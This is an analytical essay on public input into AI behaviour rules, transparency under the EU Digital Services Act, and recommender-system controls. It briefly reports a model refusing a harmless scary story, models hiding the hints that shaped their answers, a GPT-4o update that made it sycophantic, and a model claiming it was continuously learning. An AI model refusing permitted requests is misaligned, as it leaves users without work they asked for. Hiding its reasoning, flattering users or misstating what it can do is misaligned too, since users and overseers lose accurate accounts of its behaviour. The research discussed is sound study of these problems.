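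The evidence about people's attitudes is more direct, though it comes from a small group of volunteers. All of them said that the charity's openness to different groups made them see the algorithm as fairer and trust it more. Employees had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but learned that many did not. One volunteer still thought the algorithm was fair but trusted the charity less after seeing that the staff put little weight on poverty, income and access to food.

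In the lecture *Social Choice and AI*, Procaccia (2026), one of the researchers on the project, calls the general approach "virtual democracy". It suits a service that makes the same kind of decision thousands of times from a few facts people can understand. Lee and colleagues used fewer than ten factors and thought a system with hundreds would need new techniques. It would be hard even to list the factors for a chatbot, which may have to comfort someone in one conversation and explain tax law in the next.

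### Principles that two opinion groups accept

Written principles can cover a much wider range of situations. Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, has a model compare answers against principles such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", then trains the model to give answers that fit them better. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) used this method with principles from the public. The team was from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation that works on public input into technology.

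They recruited a sample of 1,002 American adults that matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but the recruitment company's tools did not let them balance it by race. They included only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with family or friends, because pilots without this filter had produced more junk.

Participants used Polis, an online tool where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. After 30 votes they could add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of which came from Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants added 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They excluded "The AI should report illegal activity", for instance, because the model had no way to report anything.

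The researchers then had to choose among the statements. If they had simply taken the most popular ones, a large group could have outvoted a small one every time. They instead used software that places people on a map according to their votes, with those who voted alike close together, and divides the map into clusters. It found two opinion groups. Each statement then received a score called group-aware consensus:

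group-aware consensus = (probability that a member of group A agrees) × (probability that a member of group B agrees)

With more groups, the formula multiplies the probabilities for all of them. A score of 1 means that everyone in every group agrees, and a score of 0 means that at least one group contains nobody who does. Imagine groups of 700 and 300 people voting on two statements:

| | Group of 700 | Group of 300 | Overall support | Group-aware consensus |
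|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 98% agree (686 people) | 65% agree (195 people) | 88% | 0.98 × 0.65 = 0.637 |
| Statement 2 | 86% agree (602 people) | 86% agree (258 people) | 86% | 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.740 |

Statement 1 has more supporters but a lower score, because over a third of the smaller group don't support it. In the actual study the cut-off was effectively 0.723, so statement 2 would have entered the constitution and statement 1 would not. The formula ignores the size of a group, and the result would be the same if the smaller one had 30 members. (Huang and colleagues print group sizes of 708 and 386, which add up to more than their 1,002 participants.)

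The researchers went down the list of statements until the public constitution had 95 separate ideas, which set the cut-off at a score of 0.723. They chose 95 ideas only to match Anthropic's existing constitution, so that training would work and the comparison would be fair. If the company's constitution had been longer, they would have included more of the public's statements.

Three people then merged similar statements, settling disagreements by consensus, and the team reworded the results as instructions, producing 75 principles. About half of the concepts also appeared in the company's constitution. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour to encourage than bad behaviour to avoid.

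Huang and colleagues trained two models, called Public and Standard, that differed only in the constitution used. Human raters also compared the models in conversation, which gave each an Elo score, a rating based on how often it wins. The zero point was an earlier model, Claude Instant 1.2.

| Test | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
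| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0 | 22 |

Only the gap in harmlessness was statistically significant, and barely so. The Public model was less biased in all nine categories of a test that checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information to answer it. Huang and colleagues think the principle on accessibility may explain the comparatively large improvement on disability.

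Since the two models differed only in their constitutions, the change in principles probably caused the difference in their results. But the test doesn't show whether it mattered that the public chose those principles. Although Anthropic's staff could have written a principle about disability themselves, their own constitution lacked one, and the public asked for it.

Another test compared the models' answers with American opinion polls. Although the Public model's principles came from a representative sample, its answers matched the opinions of every political group slightly less well than the Standard model's did, by two to three percentage points. Participants had asked for an AI that doesn't take sides, and Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to the resulting principles on impartiality, which made the model decline more often to give an opinion.

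Some effects of the principles would have been hard to foresee from a list of statements. One principle was to choose the "least scary" response, which may have sounded harmless to people voting on it. But when a user asked for a very scary story about death, the Public model refused and the Standard model wrote one. Another principle was to prefer responses that indicate learning from mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the Public model replied that it was continuously learning, while the Standard model explained that new experiences did not change its answers.

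Other principles give a model little guidance. One is to choose the response with "the most good qualities", and another is to choose the most "worthwhile" response. On the median statement, the shares of participants agreeing and disagreeing were 75 percentage points apart. Huang and colleagues interpret this high level of agreement as a sign that public input could bridge partisan divides. But people who agree that an AI should be kind can still disagree about what it should tell a friend who has made a bad decision. The researchers acknowledge this problem and suggest also asking people to judge particular cases. Caputo describes a similar interest among alignment researchers in case-based reasoning, a method borrowed from law.

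### Ranked answers and OpenAI's Model Spec

In the survey it published in August 2025, OpenAI started from cases. It recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could write their comments in their own language. OpenAI did not ask them to read the Model Spec. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. For each prompt, they ranked four answers, explained the ranking, scored ready-made criteria and wrote their own. Three of the answers represented different opinions about how to respond, and the fourth came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.

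To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers to every prompt according to the Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

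The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public support for the Model Spec than it may appear. The Spec leaves room for interpretation, and OpenAI acknowledges that a different model might rank the answers differently. OpenAI had also trained the ranking model on human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the written rules. And because the figure is an average, it could be high even if people in one country often disagreed with the Spec.

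OpenAI then tried two methods of finding changes to the Spec that would reduce the disagreements. In one, a reasoning model read the rankings and comments, proposed new wording, and checked whether that wording brought its own rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' comments supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as what participants would want when someone hinted at suicide without mentioning it. But a researcher can't read all the comments from a much larger group.

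OpenAI staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy, existing product plans and risks that the survey could not detect. Changes at higher levels of authority in the Spec were less likely to be accepted.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by a company that sells AI services, gives the wording before and after one change that OpenAI adopted. The earlier text allowed "general" persuasive political content as long as it did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new text allows such content for "an unspecified or broad audience" under the same condition, and adds that the content may be about a particular politician, party or campaign.

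OwnYourAI also describes two proposals that OpenAI did not adopt. Many participants wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI refused because of the risk that someone would use this to target huge numbers of people individually. A large share also wanted the model to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI had already intended to allow this but postponed it, saying it needed more research and product work to do so responsibly. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), an article on an AI news site, gives the same account of all three decisions.

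OpenAI had a reasonable case on political targeting. It points out that its study revealed preferences about individual prompts and did not ask participants to consider wider social effects. A person ranking four answers to one request has no reason to think about what happens when a campaign makes the same request a million times. In these three examples, though, public input has so far changed the text only where it clarified what OpenAI already meant, not where people wanted something different.

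OpenAI has continued the work. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released a set of contested prompts in January, together with explicit criteria drawn from participants' values. The criteria let other researchers examine why people preferred an answer, which a ranking alone doesn't show. Scores based on the criteria predicted how people would rank answers that hadn't been used to create the scores, and revealed differences in behaviour between GPT-5 models. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* listed collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms the company was investing in.

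Anthropic has gathered opinions on a far larger scale. In June, Anthropic (2026) published the first results of its Public Record, from a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025. Losing jobs to AI was the most common fear in every state, shared by 64% of respondents. Anthropic's *Hard questions* also mentions a survey of 81,000 Claude users. These surveys asked about hopes and concerns, which are much harder to turn into rules than ranked answers or proposed principles. A company that knows people fear for their jobs still has to decide whether its model should behave differently as a result.

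### What a voting rule cannot do

People often worry that putting rules to a vote will let the majority get its way on everything. The Borda count and group-aware consensus both depart from majority rule, but each has a drawback.

Under the Borda count, an option can lose even if most people rank it first. Suppose three voters prefer the pantry to the shelter and the shelter to the club, while two prefer the shelter to the club and the club to the pantry. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice earns one, the shelter wins with seven points to the pantry's six. A supporter of the Borda count would say that the shelter is acceptable to everyone, but the three voters might object that the majority preferred the pantry.

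Group-aware consensus protects a smaller group from rules it dislikes, but only if that group votes differently from others on the statements presented. If blind users voted much like everyone else on most subjects, the software would not put them in a group of their own, and their views on accessibility would count no more than in an ordinary vote. Huang and colleagues did not analyse votes by demographic group, both to protect privacy and to avoid claiming to speak for anyone.

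The method also makes it easier to block a rule than to pass one. Participants considered a statement that the AI should put the common good before individual rights, and another that put individual liberty first. Neither had enough support across the two groups to enter the constitution. The opening statements about the needs of marginalised communities, free speech, non-Western perspectives and support for democracy are missing from it too. When people are divided on a matter, the method leaves it out. The model still has to answer questions about it, and how it does so depends on its other training, which nobody voted on.

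Could a better formula avoid such problems? Social choice theory gives a partly discouraging answer. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered every rule that takes people's rankings of three or more options and produces a single group ranking. He assumed that there are at least two voters, that they may rank the options in any order, and that the group ranking must be consistent, so that a group that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. He proved that no such rule can always meet these three conditions:

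- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how each person orders those two, and other options make no difference.
- No single person's ranking always determines the group's.

Majority voting on pairs of options can fail to give a consistent ranking. Suppose one voter ranks three options pantry, shelter, club, from best to worst. A second ranks them shelter, club, pantry, and a third ranks them club, pantry, shelter. Two of the three prefer the pantry to the shelter, two prefer the shelter to the club, and two prefer the club to the pantry, so a majority prefers another option whichever one wins.

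The Borda count always gives a consistent ranking but breaks the second condition. In the earlier example with two voters, the shelter beat the pantry by three points to two, with the club last. If the club closes for the day, the voters disagree on the two remaining options, and the result is a tie. The shelter had won only because a losing option was on the list. This could happen at 412 Food Rescue, where the eligible recipients change with their opening hours and the type of food.

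Arrow's theorem does not directly apply to group-aware consensus, because participants judge statements one at a time and do not rank them. But principles accepted this way can conflict, and the votes do not show which should take priority. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model, and they think choosing between conflicting principles will need much more human input.

Participation can still be useful despite the theorem. Elections have the same limits, and many groups of voters have preferences that avoid the problem. But no formula is neutral, so whoever picks it has some influence over the outcome. Lee and colleagues explained the Borda count to participants and asked for their opinion. Participants liked that every organisation received a score, though some had trouble thinking of an alternative to compare it with.

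Voters may also try to influence the result by misstating their preferences. Lee and colleagues consider this nearly impossible in their system because each person's model takes part in many unpredictable decisions. Their argument seems sound for a donor with about 2% of the vote, but less convincing for an employee with about 15%, who would also know the daily pattern of donations. The researchers agree that the argument needs testing in practice.

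### Who writes the questions and who checks the answers

Organisers influence the result when they choose what to ask people. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* uses the example of assigning students to schools to argue that collecting individual preferences may hold back progress towards social justice. Parents can rank the schools on a form, but they can't use the ranking to say that the city should have more good schools. The paper accepts preferences as a useful signal but argues that people should also have more expressive and inclusive ways to take part.

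The objection applies to the food charity, where participants could say which of two organisations should receive a carload of bread but not whether the charity should look for more bread. OpenAI's participants had somewhat more freedom, since they could write comments and criteria, but OpenAI generated the answers and chose prompts on which it expected opinions to differ. The results therefore can't reveal a problem that nobody at the company had thought to include. Polis lets participants raise new subjects, which is its main advantage over a survey, but the moderators decided which subjects were relevant, and the researchers' opening statements showed people what a suitable statement looked like. Huang and colleagues doubt that these opening statements made much difference, because they were only 21 of the 275 statements.

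Every project needed some choices of this kind, but the researchers made many of them open to inspection. Huang and colleagues published the anonymised votes and the code they used to select statements, and OpenAI released its dataset. Someone who thinks the 0.723 cut-off was too strict can work out what a lower one would have let in. A decision to leave a subject out from the start is harder to check.

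Participants can catch mistakes only if they see how the organisers interpreted their answers. Lee and colleagues showed each participant their own model, the average model for each stakeholder group and the final recommendations. OpenAI did not check its final proposals with participants, and it acknowledges that it may have misinterpreted them. For example, people who prefer a blunt answer to a question about a flat Earth might want the model to be blunt about all false beliefs, or only about those that nobody around them holds. Their rankings fit both rules, but the rules would lead to very different answers about a religious belief or a disputed medical treatment.

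The obvious remedy is to show the participants the proposed rule, with examples of how a model would behave under it. OpenAI agrees that this is the only way to find out what people think of a change. Huang and colleagues similarly suggest that participants see examples of a model's behaviour before they vote and be able to discuss the principles with one another. Someone who had seen the refused ghost story might have voted differently on whether an AI should be scary.

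All of this takes time. The food project needed four or five sessions with each participant, and eight of the 23 dropped out because their jobs or schedules changed. A developer that wanted the same depth from 1,000 people in 19 countries would need thousands of sessions and might have replaced the model by the time they ended.

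## What transparency lets people see and change

Showing participants a proposed rule is a form of transparency. Transparency can also help people who had no part in writing the rules. A developer or platform can disclose the rules a system should follow, the reasons for a particular decision, how the system behaves across many decisions, and changes to any of these.

| What is disclosed | Example | Who can use it | What they can do with it |
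|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | A behaviour specification | Users, journalists, researchers | Tell an error from a policy, or criticise the policy |
| Reasons | A notice explaining why a platform removed a post | The person who posted it | Decide whether to challenge the decision, and on what grounds |
| Conduct | Test scores or counts of removed posts | Researchers and regulators | Find patterns that no single case would show |
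| Changes | A version history | People who relied on the earlier behaviour | Object, adapt or leave |

### Published rules and whether models follow them

In its March 2026 account of the Model Spec, OpenAI argued that publishing the behaviour it aims for helps people tell whether what a model does is "a bug or a feature". For example, the Spec considers a request for a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI wants the model to write the plan, and counts a reply that dwells on the ethics of tobacco as a violation. An entrepreneur who gets a lecture can therefore report an error, while a health campaigner who objects to the plan knows that the model did what OpenAI intended and has to argue for a different rule.

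Anthropic gave a similar reason for publishing its new constitution in January 2026, but it wrote the document mainly for Claude and uses it in training. OpenAI writes mainly for people, and wants rules precise enough for two readers to agree on whether an answer breaks them. Anthropic keeps firm rules for a few high-stakes behaviours and otherwise explains its reasons, hoping that Claude will use good judgment in new situations. It acknowledges that specific rules can be more predictable and easier to test. Someone who finds Claude too cautious about a medical question might struggle to show that the answer was a mistake, because they could find support in the constitution for both frankness and caution.

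Some published commitments are impossible to check from a model's answers. OpenAI promises never to use its own hidden instructions in ChatGPT to deliberately compromise objectivity. It also says it does not intend to optimise answers for revenue, or for time in the app that doesn't benefit the user. A user who gets a slanted answer can't tell whether anyone intended the slant.

People need evidence that models follow even ordinary rules. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Chan warns that without such evidence people may trust a model that ignores its specification. A developer could also respond to public input, such as answers to surveys like OpenAI's, by rewriting the specification without changing the model.

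*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports OpenAI's tests of its own models on 596 short prompts, which cover 225 clauses of the company's Model Spec. In one, a developer has told the model to reply only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three to choose from. The model passes if it writes just one. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, reads the Spec, the conversation and a note on what counts as compliance for that prompt, then scores the answer from 1 to 7. It scores each answer five times, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliance. GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89%, and GPT-5.4 Thinking, a later model, on 87%.

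Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because the figures don't reflect how important each rule is or how often each situation comes up. Some of the improvement comes from judging older models by rules that OpenAI wrote after training them. The grader also marked its own answers, which got the highest score, so a second judge would have been useful. The prompts are simple, everyday text requests that predate the October 2026 revision of the Spec. They don't include attempts to trick the model or tasks in which it acts as an agent.

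*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) audited 16 models independently of the companies that made them. It proposed, as a minimum standard, that a developer's model should satisfy the developer's own rules when the same model acts as judge. Anthropic scored 82%, OpenAI 76% and Google 64%. These scores aren't directly comparable, because each company had different rules. Google's rules came from Sparrow, a research chatbot from 2022, and Chan doubts whether they still apply to Google's models.

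One set of low scores in the audit exposed a fault in OpenAI's specification. A rule told models to disclaim expertise and offer only generic safety advice when someone was in a dangerous situation, so the judges failed several models for explaining how to perform CPR. Training a model to score better on this rule could have made it less useful in an emergency. Because the rule was public, outsiders could see that its wording was the problem.

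They can do this only for failures that somebody notices. Chan points out that users may not realise a model has manipulated them, and that short tests can miss safeguards that weaken over very long conversations. He also worries that pressure to report high compliance could lead developers to write vaguer rules or leave out those that are hard to meet.

### Reasons for a single decision

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to explain individual decisions to restrict it. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, lists what this statement of reasons must contain:

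- the restriction and, where relevant, where it applies and for how long
- the facts the company relied on
- whether it used automated means
- the law or contract term it applied, and why the content falls under it
- how the user can seek redress

The cook whose recipe videos a classifier mislabelled as clickbait would learn about the label and where to appeal if the platform treats clickbait as a breach of its terms. If clickbait only lowers a video's place in the ordinary ranking, the cook might receive no statement.

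The Act requires a more general disclosure for ranking. Under Article 27, platforms must describe the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. They must identify the most significant criteria and explain why some matter more than others. The cook might learn that viewing history counts heavily, but not that one video about salads had led to a week of dieting videos.

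Some platforms add a note to individual items explaining why the user is seeing them. *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that these notes name broad categories of data without showing how much each one counted. The researchers mocked up a TikTok feed in which a coloured icon marked the main source of data behind each recommendation, such as the user's age and location or their past clicks, and interviewed 19 people who had tried it. Participants said the features helped them interpret the recommendations, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether they understood the system better than users of an ordinary feed.

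The usefulness of a statement of reasons also depends on what the platform writes in it. Brandes examined 25 statements by 25 platforms from the EU's public database of these decisions. In 18, no free text explained why the content fell under the rule. Such a statement might cite a ban on harassment without identifying the words that broke it, which leaves the user little to dispute. The figure is rough because a language model coded the statements and Brandes alone checked its work. The public records also omit personal data, so the notices that users received may have included more detail.

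Brandes also tested software checks on artificial records. The checks could detect whether every required field was filled in, but a false record passed all of them. US courts deal with a similar problem by judging a government agency on the grounds it gave when it acted and distrusting reasons it supplies later.

Language models can produce misleading reasons in this way. In the 2023 paper *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues showed models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then leaned towards A on new questions, even when it was wrong, and justified their choice without mentioning the pattern. In the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions for models that write out their reasoning. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged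 the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. Newer models may have different rates. If a platform had a model explain why it removed a post, the explanation could cite a rule that played no part in the decision, and the user would waste an appeal on it.

### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

Even an accurate explanation may not help people notice when a system is wrong, and several experiments have found that it can make them less likely to notice.

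In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with help from a language model that was sometimes wrong. The researchers varied whether the model's answers came with an explanation, with sources or with an explanation that contradicted itself. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when they had sources or could see that the explanation was inconsistent.

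Showing people a model's inner workings can also backfire. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple formula. Some saw how the formula weighed each feature of an apartment, while others saw only its prediction. Those who saw the weights in a short formula were better at guessing what it would predict. But people who saw the weights were worse at spotting and correcting the formula's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

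Vasconcelos and colleagues found a more encouraging result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Across five studies, 731 participants solved mazes with a simulated AI that sometimes gave wrong directions. Explanations reduced blind agreement when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to check. People seem to weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. This fits the effect of sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment, since a source gives the reader something to check. It also suggests that a statement of reasons should quote the offending sentence, so the user can quickly compare it with the rule.

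The evidence on challenging decisions is less direct. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), Schoeffer and colleagues had people judge someone's occupation from a short biography with an AI's help. When the explanation highlighted words that were plainly linked to gender and irrelevant to the job, people overrode recommendations that fitted gender stereotypes. When it highlighted words that seemed relevant, they tended to accept stereotyped errors. The explanations did not help them distinguish right recommendations from wrong ones. A company could therefore discourage objections without lying, by highlighting factors that look relevant.

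*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita et al., 2023) examines how algorithmic decisions seem to the people they affect. In the study, 267 people judged an imaginary loan decision, which came with or without an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest it. Explanations made people feel better informed, and the chance to contest made the procedure seem fairer. But the study measured opinions about an imaginary loan, and someone who has really lost a loan or an account may behave differently. A good explanation might also persuade some people that they have no case, which would be a benefit if the decision was right.

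### A system's conduct across many decisions

One user can't tell whether a removed post was an isolated mistake, because that requires seeing many decisions together. Platforms in the EU must send their statements of reasons to the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, which in September 2026 held 3.8 billion statements from the previous 180 days. They came from 367 active platforms, and 43% of the decisions were fully automated. The most common ground was "other violation" of the platform's terms, which gives the public very little information.

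Large platforms also publish reports with totals for each half-year. In Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, the researchers compared these reports with the database for eight social media platforms in the second half of 2025. The comparison covered 630 million statements. For actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their terms, the two sources should give the same number, but they often didn't:

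| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| X | None | 20.87 million |

The records were often late as well. The law requires platforms to submit them without undue delay, but the median delay was 17.6 days at TikTok and 30.9 days at X. X also recorded nearly all its decisions in the database as made without automation and on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. Yet X's half-yearly report was among the best of the eight, and the researchers suspect that separate teams produce the report and the database records.

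Accurate figures can mislead too. YouTube reported that its automated moderation of users' content was 98.9% accurate but had a recall of only 0.15%. Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that a system catches. If 100 of 10,000 videos break the rules, software that flags nothing is right about the other 9,900, so it is 99% accurate but has a recall of zero. Anyone who read only YouTube's accuracy figure would have thought that the system worked well, but the recall figure suggests that it missed almost all rule-breaking content, unless YouTube calculated recall in an unusual way.

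Auditors have found problems with the DSA Transparency Database since it opened. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), which covered the database's first 100 days, reported widespread inconsistencies. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025) found that platforms filled in all the required fields but gave some incorrect times for their decisions. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) attributes the problems partly to the fact that platforms report on themselves and can choose what to reveal.

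Researchers and regulators are best placed to use this material. Users can't look up their own removed posts, because the records don't identify people or link to particular content. The European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*, a notice from December 2026, reports that the Commission had just met large platforms and national regulators to discuss the quality of the data and the inconsistencies. So people with power over the platforms are now discussing what the audits examined, although the notice mentions no deadlines or penalties.

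These duties are starting to reach chatbots. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Search engines of that size must publish transparency reports twice a year. But the database collects online platforms' decisions about content users have posted, so it is unlikely to show how often a chatbot refuses to answer a question.

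### Changes to rules and models

A public version history lets people object to a change in the rules if they notice it. OpenAI keeps old versions of its Model Spec online and lists the main changes with each new one, but it said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) that it would not announce every update in a blog post. Most users therefore depend on someone willing to compare the texts. When thezvi did so in November 2026, he noticed that loving humanity and being curious no longer had sections of their own. OpenAI had described such cuts as retiring style guidance, but he thought they mattered more than that. He could make the case because both versions were public.

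A model can change while its rules stay the same. Ahmed and colleagues cite an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model more sycophantic (more inclined to flatter or agree with users), although this went against OpenAI's specification. They also cite studies showing that companies may serve compressed versions of a model without saying so. Compression makes a model cheaper to run but can alter its answers. A user who noticed a difference would find no record of it in the version history of the rules.

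The instructions placed before a conversation can also change. In July 2025, an unauthorised change to these instructions led Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make frequent antisemitic comments. Chan notes that the risk framework xAI published the following month described no measures against such changes. He suggests that developers could use hardware-generated signatures to let outsiders verify that the instructions in use match the published ones, though this might slow the system down. He also wants developers to keep a public list of serious violations, linked to the rules the model broke, so that people can tell an isolated incident from a pattern.

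### Seeing a system without having power over it

*Seeing without Knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) makes the best-known objection to relying on transparency. It argues that people can see inside a system without understanding it, and can understand it without being able to change it. A company can also disclose so much that the important parts are hard to find. And transparency leaves individuals to find, interpret and act on the information, although they may have no way to make the company respond.

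*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the yearly reports required under the Act as long, legalistic and often hard to understand. Its publisher, Tech Policy Press, built a tool that lets AI assistants search them. One finding was clear, however. For the second year running, an independent auditor rated the pornography site Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors. The company again refused to introduce age verification across the site, saying it would drive people to less safe alternatives and threaten adults' privacy. The finding was public, but it had not yet changed the company's position.

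Defenders of transparency can accept all of this and still argue that other remedies depend on it. Brandes points out that nobody can contest a rule or a piece of evidence that no one recorded, but concedes that a record creates neither a right to challenge a decision nor a procedure for doing so. Where a procedure exists, it can change the outcome. According to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, independent dispute bodies overturned platforms' decisions in 52% of the disputes they resolved. People who expect to win are more likely to bring a case, so this doesn't mean that platforms get half of their decisions wrong.

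Ananny and Crawford would also keep transparency, but they wanted people to hold whole systems to account, including the institutions and people around an algorithm, instead of expecting to learn everything by looking inside it. A regulator that can punish poor disclosure has some of the power that an individual reader lacks. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) examines the first fine on a very large platform under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because X's advertisement archive was inaccessible and X had restricted researchers' access to public data. The Commission did not publish its reasoning, and outsiders could study it only after a committee of the US House of Representatives released the decision.

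## What users can control while a system runs

Some systems give users a little control through buttons and settings that change what the system does for them. Recommender systems have offered such controls for years, so researchers have had time to test them. Language models are more flexible because users can ask for changes in ordinary words, but the developer decides which requests the model should follow.

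### From a button press to a changed feed

A recommender typically gathers candidate items, scores each one and shows those with the highest scores. When someone presses "not interested" on a video, the platform records the person and the video. It may then remove that video, or everything from the same channel, from the candidates. It may also lower the scores of similar videos for that person, and it can use the press as training data for the model that ranks videos for everyone.

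Twitter, now called X, published much of its ranking code in 2023, including the weights it used. For each post, the software estimated how likely the user was to take various actions, multiplied each probability by a weight and added up the results. A like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5. Negative feedback, such as asking to see less from an author, had a weight of −74. With only these three actions, the formula is:

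score = 0.5 × P(like) + 13.5 × P(reply) − 74 × P(negative feedback)

Suppose the software predicts that a post has a 10% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of negative feedback. The post's score is 0.05 + 0.27 − 0.074 = 0.246. The user then asks to see less of this kind of post. If the predicted chance of negative feedback on the next similar post rises to 1%, that post scores −0.42 and will probably disappear from view. If it rises only to 0.2%, the post scores 0.172 and may stay near the top.

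The user sees none of these numbers. The cook who is tired of dieting videos can't tell whether the button will affect one video, one creator or the whole subject. The cook's later viewing also affects the recommendations, because watching another dieting video to the end counts as a sign of interest.

### What audits of the buttons found

*Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), a study for Mozilla, tested YouTube's user controls. Volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly assigned them to one of six groups. In five groups, the extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. The button sent YouTube one of the platform's own signals in four of these groups and did nothing in the fifth. The sixth group had no button. Because the first five groups saw the same button, any difference in their later recommendations probably came from the signal it sent.

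Between December 2021 and June 2022, Mozilla recorded about 568 million recommendations to 22,722 people, of whom 6,147 rejected at least one video. Mozilla called a recommendation bad if it resembled a video the person had already rejected. Research assistants judged 44,434 of the 163 million pairs of videos, and a machine learning model assessed the rest.

Mozilla reported the share of bad recommendations that each signal prevented, compared with the button that did nothing. Tubefilter (2022), a news site about online video, gave most of the underlying rates:

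| Signal sent by the button | Bad recommendations prevented | Rate of bad recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 39% |
| Not interested | 11% | 35% |
| Dislike | 12% | 35% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 28% |
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | About 22%, calculated from the other figures |

The rates are shares of video pairs, not of participants as Tubefilter describes them. Mozilla calculated them from pairs with a high risk of being similar, so 39% is not the share of unwanted videos in an ordinary YouTube feed. Comparing the rates for different signals is more informative.

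MIT Technology Review (2022) observed that YouTube's more effective tools let users give an instruction, while the others let them express a feeling. "Don't recommend channel" identifies a channel to filter out, although some videos from blocked channels still got through. With "Not interested", YouTube has to infer what the person disliked. It also had to infer much when users removed a video from their watch history. One volunteer removed a video about a grandmother who ate raw cookie dough, illustrated with an X-ray of broken bones. Over the next three months, YouTube kept recommending similar medical stories, such as one about a man who drank glowsticks.

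According to 9to5Google, YouTube objected that its controls deliberately do not filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. Rejecting one story about a strange diet, for example, was not meant to stop the others. Mozilla conceded that a single rejection might not justify hiding everything similar, and that volunteers may have kept watching such videos, but replied that YouTube offers no other tools for avoiding unwanted recommendations. Both could be right, because the button may work as YouTube intended but not as users expect.

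In another YouTube experiment, "not interested" worked far better. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, used programs that posed as users. Each program watched 40 videos on one topic, such as atheist criticism of religion or right-wing American politics, and then tried one method of removing that topic. Pressing "not interested" worked best, removing an average of 88% of the topic's videos from the homepage. No method significantly reduced the topic in the list beside a playing video, but watching the 40 videos had little effect on that list to begin with.

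The gap between 88% and 11% probably has several causes. The programs looked for the topic each time they loaded the homepage, pressed the button whenever they found it and watched nothing in the meantime. The Mozilla volunteers who rejected any videos rejected about five each and otherwise used YouTube as they liked. Mozilla also included recommendations beside playing videos, where Liu and colleagues found little effect, and the two teams defined similarity differently. The button therefore seems able to clear a topic from the homepage for someone who keeps pressing it and avoids the topic, but someone who presses it occasionally should expect much less.

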